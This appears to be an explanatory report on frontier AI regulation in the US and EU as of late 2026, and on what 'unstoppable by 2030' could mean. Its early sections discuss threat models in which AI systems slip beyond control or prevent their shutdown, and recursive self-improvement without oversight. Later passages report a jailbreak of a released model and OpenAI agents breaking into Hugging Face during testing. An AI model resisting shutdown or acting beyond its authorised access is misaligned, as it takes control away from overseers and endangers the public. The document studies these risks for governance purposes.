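# Is AI development unregulated, and could it become unstoppable by 2030?

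## What does it mean to call AI development unregulated and unstoppable?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The best-known in December 2026 are OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, all made by American companies. Their competitors include xAI, Meta and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. Critics of these companies often claim both that no government meaningfully regulates AI development and that by about 2030 nobody may be able to stop it. Much of the disagreement over these claims arises because people mean quite different things by "unregulated" and by "unstoppable".

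### How developers build and use a frontier model

Almost every important AI system today is a neural network, a mathematical structure made of billions or trillions of numbers called "weights". A computer, rather than a person, sets these weights during training. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes training as a long series of small adjustments to the weights that improve the network's score on some task. The resulting systems work well, but their makers understand them poorly because nobody can predict a model's future behaviour by reading its weights.

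Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, distinguishes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the network learns to predict text, and engineers track its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. This stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

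Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Debates about regulation often use 10^26 FLOP as a reference point. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, but 30,000 such chips running without a break would need about 39 days. This is why people who want to slow AI down are interested in chips. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a company co-founder cited in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026).

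A company with a finished model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it withdraw the model later. It can also publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify this open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. A third option is internal deployment, where a company uses a model in its own work, including AI research, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. A company's internal models can therefore be much more capable than its public ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, lists three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

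Internal deployment matters most because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors and each generation speeds up work on the next. "Full" RSI would need no human researchers. Progress could then compound until years of advances fit into months. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* describes this possibility alongside the risk that progress outstrips human oversight. Kaplan, who works at a leading developer, argues that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although the loss curve alone does not show how much AI contributed to the acceleration.

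### A ladder of state powers

Governments can do many different things to an AI developer, and it helps to set them out from the weakest to the strongest.

| Power | What it means for the developer | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| General law only | The rules on fraud, negligence or privacy that bind any company bind this one too | Everything specific to AI |
| Duty to disclose | It must tell officials or the public certain things, such as its safety policy or a serious accident | What the policy contains |
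| Duty to assess risk | It must study how its model could cause harm and record the results | How much risk to accept |
| Testing by outsiders | People whom it does not control examine the model | Whether to act on their findings |
| Permission to release | It may not offer the model to the public until a regulator agrees | What it trains, and what it uses internally |
| Permission to train | It may not start a large training run until a regulator agrees | How to do the work within the permit |
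| Power to halt | Officials can order it to stop training, using or releasing a particular model | Nothing, for that model, unless a court steps in |

The order is rough. A government could have the power to halt development without requiring developers to disclose anything, but its officials would hardly know when to use it. General law also has more force than its place at the bottom suggests, because the prospect of large damages can change a company's conduct in advance. But it doesn't make anyone responsible for examining a model before it causes harm.

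"Unregulated" can mean that any of these is missing. A country might require developers to publish a safety policy and report accidents, but let them train and release any model without permission. Calling AI development there "unregulated" would be wrong if it meant that no AI law binds the companies, but right if it meant that no official has to approve a dangerous model before it goes on sale.

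Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a charge that many critics share. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* describes a handful of massive private companies racing one another to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "with little meaningful regulation or external oversight". By AGI, Aguirre means a system that combines high autonomy, broad scope and high competence at a level matching or exceeding the best humans. The essay's proposals show what Aguirre would count as "meaningful" regulation: hard caps on compute, strict liability for the most dangerous systems, and extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before a developer builds or deploys one. Someone with those standards would call a country nearly unregulated even if its developers had to disclose and assess a great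 deal. The essay dates from March 2025, so it cannot describe the law at the end of 2026.

The text accompanying the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal signed by Nobel laureates and former heads of state, makes a narrower criticism. Companies have written policies that name the risks they would find intolerable, but nothing stops a company from "setting thresholds too high, or not setting them at all". In the table's terms, developers both assess the risk and decide how much of it everyone else must bear. A law that only required them to publish the assessment would still leave that decision to them.

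Governments can also have strong powers over AI developers without a permanent permit system. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, told the BBC in December 2026 that AI training should stop, though current models could stay in use. Tallinn said it was a step in the right direction that the Trump administration had stopped the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, Dina reports. This suggests that American officials have some power over frontier developers. But one intervention does not amount to a rule that every developer must ask permission first, and stopping a public release does not by itself prevent the company from using the model internally.

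### Three senses of "unstoppable"

A slowdown in AI development lowers the pace of capability gains, a pause stops them for a set time, and a halt stops them until stated conditions are met. People who call AI unstoppable usually mean that it can't be halted, which may mean any of three things.

Development is *politically unstoppable* if no government or coalition able to halt it is willing to, or likely to become willing. This can be true even if the machines are in known locations and could easily be switched off. According to Aguirre, it happens because whenever someone proposes caution, others object that their rivals will rush ahead, so no participant feels able to stop alone.

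A halt is *unenforceable* if a government has ordered it but people can still build dangerous models on hardware that the authorities cannot find or control. Enforcement therefore depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried, because of Anthropic's disclosure about training compute, that an agreement that monitors only large computing clusters may miss models that smaller ones can train. A reply on the same page pointed out that the disclosure covers "most" of the year's Claude models, so the most capable ones may have used more.

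AI is *beyond shutdown* if AI systems can prevent people from switching them off. A government might then be unable to switch them off even if it wanted to and had a complete register of chips.

These claims concern politics, hardware and the behaviour of machines, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. Aguirre, for example, thinks a halt could be enforced by limiting compute, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. He names "political and social will" as the key missing ingredient, but thinks this obstacle can be removed. He also expects AI to slip beyond human control if the race goes on, and fears that people will then be unable to switch it off. Showing that governments can count chips would therefore not contradict him.

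### Points of no return

"Unstoppable by 2030" implies a point after which efforts to stop AI development would fail. Gabriel Alfour's essay *AI Timelines and Points of No Return* describes two such points. The hard point of no return comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft one comes when people could still turn the systems off but will not, for instance because the economy, the military or their own romantic lives have become too entangled with them. Alfour thinks the soft point is underrated, quite likely to come first, and roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one.

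One reader asked whether the soft point had clearly passed already. Another recalled that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying users because the public liked it. This fits the idea of systems that people do not want to lose, but it fits less well with the full essay's definition, in which the systems could in theory be turned off but "there is not enough geopolitical will left to do so". OpenAI's decision to restore a model its customers liked is little evidence of what a frightened government would do.

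A commenter questioned that definition, asking how a lack of political will could be a point of no return when political will comes and goes. The commenter could imagine Xi Jinping deciding that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) must be stopped and lining China up behind the policy. Voters in a democracy might also elect an anti-AI party after the labour market collapsed, although an election cycle could be too slow. Alfour replied that the definition should have made clear that there is no going back. He fears a situation so captive that "there's not really any independent will to govern left anymore". He added that a single G20 country could once conceivably have made a ban on superintelligence its own priority, but that this is no longer conceivable.

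The reply saves the concept but makes it harder to apply. During a lull in political will, people cannot tell whether the loss is permanent until they see what happens later. Calling AI politically unstoppable is therefore always a forecast, and someone who says that the soft point has already passed needs to show why political will cannot return, not just that it is missing today. The commenter's scenarios are speculative, but they are enough to justify this burden of proof.

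The idea that the last chance to reduce the risk might pass unnoticed goes back at least to 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) argued that the date to worry about is the one after which people trying to reduce the risk can no longer reduce it much. That could be years before any AI visibly governs anything. Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman system is still confined to a laboratory, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rival developers will soon have their own, and there is too little time left to persuade them. In the second, modest AI systems earn so much money that political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the third, tools of persuasion have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the danger seriously.

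No machine has seized power in any of these cases, and the second is very nearly Alfour's soft point. AI could therefore have become unstoppable by 2030 even if that year is calm and people appear to be in charge. This makes the claim hard to test, especially since Kokotajlo allows that people may lose influence gradually and may have begun losing it years ago. If so, there may be no specific date when AI became unstoppable. The practical advice still holds, because people who wait for unmistakable proof may get it too late to use it. Geoffrey Irving (2026) raises a similar concern in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

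### Who holds which view

Most people who warn about the dangers of AI think a halt or slowdown is still possible. Aguirre calls superhuman AI "far from inevitable". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) say catastrophe is highly likely on the default path and set out research on how to leave it. Nikola Jurkovic of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compares humanity's chance of surviving to the end of 2030 to a coin toss, but only "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). Kokotajlo and five co-authors now want to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

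Others have long said that AI development can already no longer be halted. In ITPro's 2023 article *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, the computer scientist Greg Benson called a pause "virtually impossible" because individuals could build and run their own language models. This is "unstoppable" in the sense that a halt could not be enforced, and the argument is stronger for small models than for frontier ones.

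A third group thinks ordinary government can manage AI. In the same ITPro article, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind backed British plans for rules that fit the context in which people use AI. An essay in the magazine *Noema*, excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, describes talk of inevitability as "politics masked as predictions" and argues that democratic publics should decide which AI systems society builds.

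*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* takes a middle position. It argues that the case for being able to slow down is strong, and that the hard questions are whether particular restraints are feasible and desirable, especially between countries.

Others see more danger in regulation. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* warns that even a pause lawfully enacted by a legislature could do net harm, if the AI it blocked would never have become dangerous and would have helped economic growth and medical research. Some critics also suspect the large developers of asking for rules to protect their lead. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) expresses some of that suspicion, but argues that governments should still take Anthropic's warning seriously, without letting it become cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating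 the rivalry with Beijing.

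## What binds frontier developers in the United States?

Congress has passed no law specifically governing how companies train or release frontier models. American developers are instead subject to presidential orders, voluntary agreements, state disclosure laws and the laws that apply to every business. In the summer of 2026, federal officials also took actions that their published rules did not provide for.

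### Washington's campaign against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and this one places no duty on any AI developer. Trump aimed it at the states, arguing that fifty different sets of rules would hold American companies back in a race with foreign adversaries. He wanted a single "minimally burdensome" national standard.

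The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the "onerous" ones, and states with listed laws would lose access to some of the money left in a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states that would not promise to leave such laws unenforced. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had to explain when existing federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

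None of this cancels a state law, because a president cannot do that by order. It takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), of the law firm Latham & Watkins, expected legal hurdles and called the order's full impact uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. But the Colorado law concerns discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, which has little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

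In March 2026 the White House (2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which an executive order could not do. It argued that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Under its legislative framework, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. The White House also advised Congress against creating any new federal body to write AI rules. If Congress adopted the framework as written, developers would lose their state duties and gain few federal ones. Bills that would displace some state laws are still before Congress.

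On the ladder of state powers, then, the December order adds nothing. It tries to keep the states from climbing.

### The June order

By the spring of 2026, officials had a reason to examine AI models before release. Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws, which hackers could use against important computer networks (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Trump was going to sign an order on pre-release review on 21 May but refused hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, an investor and his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The order he signed on 2 June was a scaled-back version, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

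*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a staged review. Federal agencies develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. If a model passes a certain threshold, the director of the National Security Agency designates it a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask officials whether a model it is still building would qualify. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with officials.

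Every stage needs the developer's consent. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the 30 days are a maximum period of access, not a compulsory wait. A company can therefore release a model while the government is still testing it. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model could avoid designation even if it were very good at helping people make pathogens or at speeding up its developer's AI research.

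Federal officials had tested models by agreement before the June order. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to their major new models before and after release. Developers can decline outside testing under both the 2024 agreements and the June order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) still thought the order significant because, though "voluntary in form", it builds lasting institutions for reviewing models before release.

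### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration took two models off the market. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which it sold to the general public, and Mythos 5, a more powerful model for cybersecurity work. On 12 June it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

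Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that officials had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow "jailbreak", a way to bypass a model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new frontier releases.

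The administration gave a different account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays Sacks's claim that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. In Sacks's telling, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. The limited outside evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who also works for an AI security company, told reporters that he had reviewed Amazon's analysis and found no risk that other public models did not also pose. Anthropic had also tested Fable's safeguards with the US government in the weeks before launch.

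On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff.

On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers that officials had approved. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It described the arrangement as temporary and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

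### Did the government have the power?

Lutnick relied on export law, which Congress designed to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. He used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect at once and requires no public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

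Whether these grounds are good enough depends mainly on whether Anthropic exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The model's weights never leave the company's servers. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on that advice since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

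The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to the model with the export rules for ordinary software. Those rules treat showing a foreigner a program's source code, the instructions that programmers write, as an export. They exclude object code, the version that a machine runs, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to something like the source. Commerce might argue that access to Fable is an export because foreigners can copy a model's abilities by training their own on its answers, a practice known as distillation. But if the possibility of working backwards does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to Fable an export.

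Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might count, such as working code for a cyberattack. This argument would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on every answer to every foreigner. The letter did not mention particular answers, and it covered citizens of friendly countries even though the military-intelligence regulation concerns a short list of hostile ones. Mayer Brown grants that reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the risk from foreign intelligence services some basis in fact, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

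One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive struck down. Lutnick withdrew the directive a week later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The administration has given no sign that it thinks it overstepped. It could send a similar letter to another company, and that company would probably comply before contesting it, as Anthropic did.

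An export letter can keep foreigners away from a model, but American employees can still use it and train the next one. Losing foreign researchers would disrupt any frontier company's work badly, and Rozenshtein notes that they may include the people needed to fix the safety problem, but it would not halt that work.

### Is the review voluntary in practice?

Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported on 17 July, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the partners themselves in their early-access programmes for models with strong cyber abilities. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve the partners in future rollouts of this kind.

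The report connected this change with Gold Eagle, a programme that the White House had launched the same week. The Free Press Journal's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI To Strengthen Cybersecurity* describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies work together to find and repair software vulnerabilities. The June order had called for such a body and had made participation voluntary. Gold Eagle's stated purpose gives the government no power over developers. According to CNBC's anonymous source, though, the programme would put the White House in charge of approving who gets new models, which comes close to requiring its permission for the early stages of a release.

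A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the administration does not approve releases, that all testing is voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is probably accurate about the law, but it is harder to accept as an account of what happened that summer. OpenAI restricted its model at the government's request two weeks after Anthropic had lost two products overnight, and a company in that position would think hard before refusing. Officials also had other ways to apply pressure. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic is fighting this in court.

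CNBC's account of Gold Eagle was partly a prediction by an anonymous source, and the restrictions that companies have publicly confirmed all date from June. Those restrictions are good evidence that the government could get its way in an alarming case, but weaker evidence that it now decides every release.

Critics in Congress and the industry dislike this informality. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that political appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that other lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is based on technical facts. Sacks, by contrast, worries about overregulation. When the Chinese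 company Moonshot AI released a model that largely caught up with the American leaders, he warned that the United States could lose the race by burdening itself with rules that other countries would ignore.

### A framework that only some companies have seen

The June order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary review, and they finished on time. On 3 August an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final but declined to describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

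The administration had previewed the framework to a selected group of technology companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026). On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Free-market groups such as Americans for Prosperity and progressive groups such as Public Citizen signed it. They warned that sharing the rules with only the largest companies could entrench those companies and let them capture the regulator.

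A large company that knows the government's review procedure can plan its release around it, while a small one cannot tell whether its next model will attract official interest or what officials will want if it does. Banks and hospitals may also come to prefer models that the government has examined, and Tech Times expected cooperation with federal testers to win these customers' trust. Developers of open-weight models also cannot take a model back if officials object after its release.

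In the administration's defence, some secrecy is reasonable. A published test of hacking ability would give developers something to train against and might give attackers ideas, and the coalition accepts that the government may need to withhold parts of the framework. In its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers" and contrasts its cooperation with industry with what it calls the top-down approach of the Biden years. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance repeated the preference for working with companies over regulating them in September.

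This is a better answer to the charge that the government is coercing developers than to the charge that it is treating them unequally. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the procedure. But the coalition pointed to a risk without documenting any small developer that the secrecy had harmed.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new official term for AI. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies agreed they should have:

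1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

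The accord originally had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on a schedule with the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) gives the schedule in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The schedule has no deadline for completing an audit.

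On paper, the accord covers more than the June order, since it deals with training models as well as releasing them, and with alignment as well as hacking. If companies carry it out well, outsiders will regularly examine what happens inside them. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Each company hires its own auditor, who sends reports to the company's board and cannot stop anything the company does.

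The signatories disagree about where the accord will lead. According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks celebrated the companies for "accepting responsibility". The January deadline will show whether six rivals can meet a common timetable, but not what happens when an auditor finds a problem that is expensive to fix.

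### California and New York

The binding rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the state amended in 2026 to resemble SB 53, takes effect a year later.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
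|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents |
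| Time allowed for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident might involve help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for these risks, addresses them and protects its model weights from theft. Before it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law also protects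 employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a promise written into the framework becomes enforceable. This could apply to the commitments in the White House accord. The law also covers internal deployment by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models.

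The statute also has clear weaknesses. The developer decides what goes into the framework and how much risk is acceptable. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for the main duties. The compute threshold may also be out of date, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly fell below it. If the company counted compute as the statute does, including any later fine-tuning, the duties for a "frontier model" do not apply to those models.

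New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's, though she kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state can refuse permission for a release or order a company to stop training.

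A court or Congress could still block these laws, but developers must obey them unless that happens. The December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the constitutional right to free speech, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. The March framework's ban on state regulation of AI development would be a greater threat to them.

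### What general law can do after harm

Ordinary consumer and liability law can be forceful after the fact, though it does not require anyone to inspect a model in advance. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* adds that the agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to the Axios report *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design.

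The FTC's main tool is the ban on deceptive practices. If a company misleads the public about how it tests its models, the agency can treat the statement as a deception. For a first offence, it usually seeks an order on future conduct, with fines if the company later breaks it. In 2021 the FTC ordered the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures without their proper consent. Laws not written specifically for AI can therefore force a company to delete a model, though only after an investigation and a settlement or judgment.

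States have also gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press, they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

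California's suit of 16 November is more relevant to frontier development. It concerns OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. The case may help settle how far a company is liable for what its models do during testing. If California wins, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its experiments better. But a lawsuit takes years and requires an injured party and a defendant that can pay, so it offers little protection against a harm too large for anyone to pay for.

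### Which powers exist

Placed on the ladder of state powers, American rules in December 2026 look like this:

| Power | In law | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| General law | Yes, federal and state | The FTC and several states are using it |
| Duty to disclose | Yes, in California; in New York from January 2027 | Companies also tell federal officials things voluntarily |
| Duty to assess risk | Partly: California holds large developers to assessment methods that they choose | The accord asks for more, without penalties |
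| Testing by outsiders | No general duty | Federal testing by consent; auditors under the accord |
| Permission to release | No; the June order disclaims it | Officials approved the first customers for two models in June 2026 |
| Permission to train | No | No |
| Power to halt | Only in part: contested export letters, and court orders after harm | Officials forced two models offline for up to 18 days |

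The largest gap is in training and internal use. No American official can require a company to get permission before it starts a training run or uses a new model for its own AI research. A president who wanted to stop such work in an emergency would have to improvise again. The obvious alternative to export law is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most American sanctions. But according to the Harvard Law Review essay, it offers even weaker grounds for restricting access to a model, partly because it exempts "informational materials". The act also requires some foreign interest in the transaction, and there could easily be none when an American company trains a model for its own use.

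## What binds frontier developers in the European Union, China and elsewhere?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law that places specific duties on frontier model developers across its entire market, and a permanent regulator that can act against them. In China, companies need a regulator's acceptance before they offer a chatbot to the public. But both systems mainly control what companies may sell, and they constrain training and internal deployment much less.

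### Which models the EU rules cover

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats a model separately from the products built on it. GPT-5.6 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is an "AI system". A model is "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and companies can build it into many products. As a rough guide, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

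The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The threshold in California and New York is ten times that, so a model trained with too little compute to fall under those state laws can still fall under the European one. This may well be true of most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

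A company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or its number of users. Compute thresholds go out of date, and the Commission may change this one without a new law unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

The rules apply to any company that supplies the EU market, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it.

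### What the developers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider of a model with systemic risk has five further duties:

1. notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it;
2. evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
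3. assess and reduce the systemic risks;
4. record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay;
5. protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

The first duty can arise before training ends, because companies plan large runs in advance and know roughly how much compute they will use. The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

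This puts the EU above California on the ladder of state powers. Developers must reduce risk as well as assess it. But they don't need permission to train or release a model, and a company that has done its assessments can go ahead without waiting for an official to agree with them.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not explain what a good evaluation is or how much risk is too much. Independent experts addressed much of this in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and made demands that went beyond the Act.

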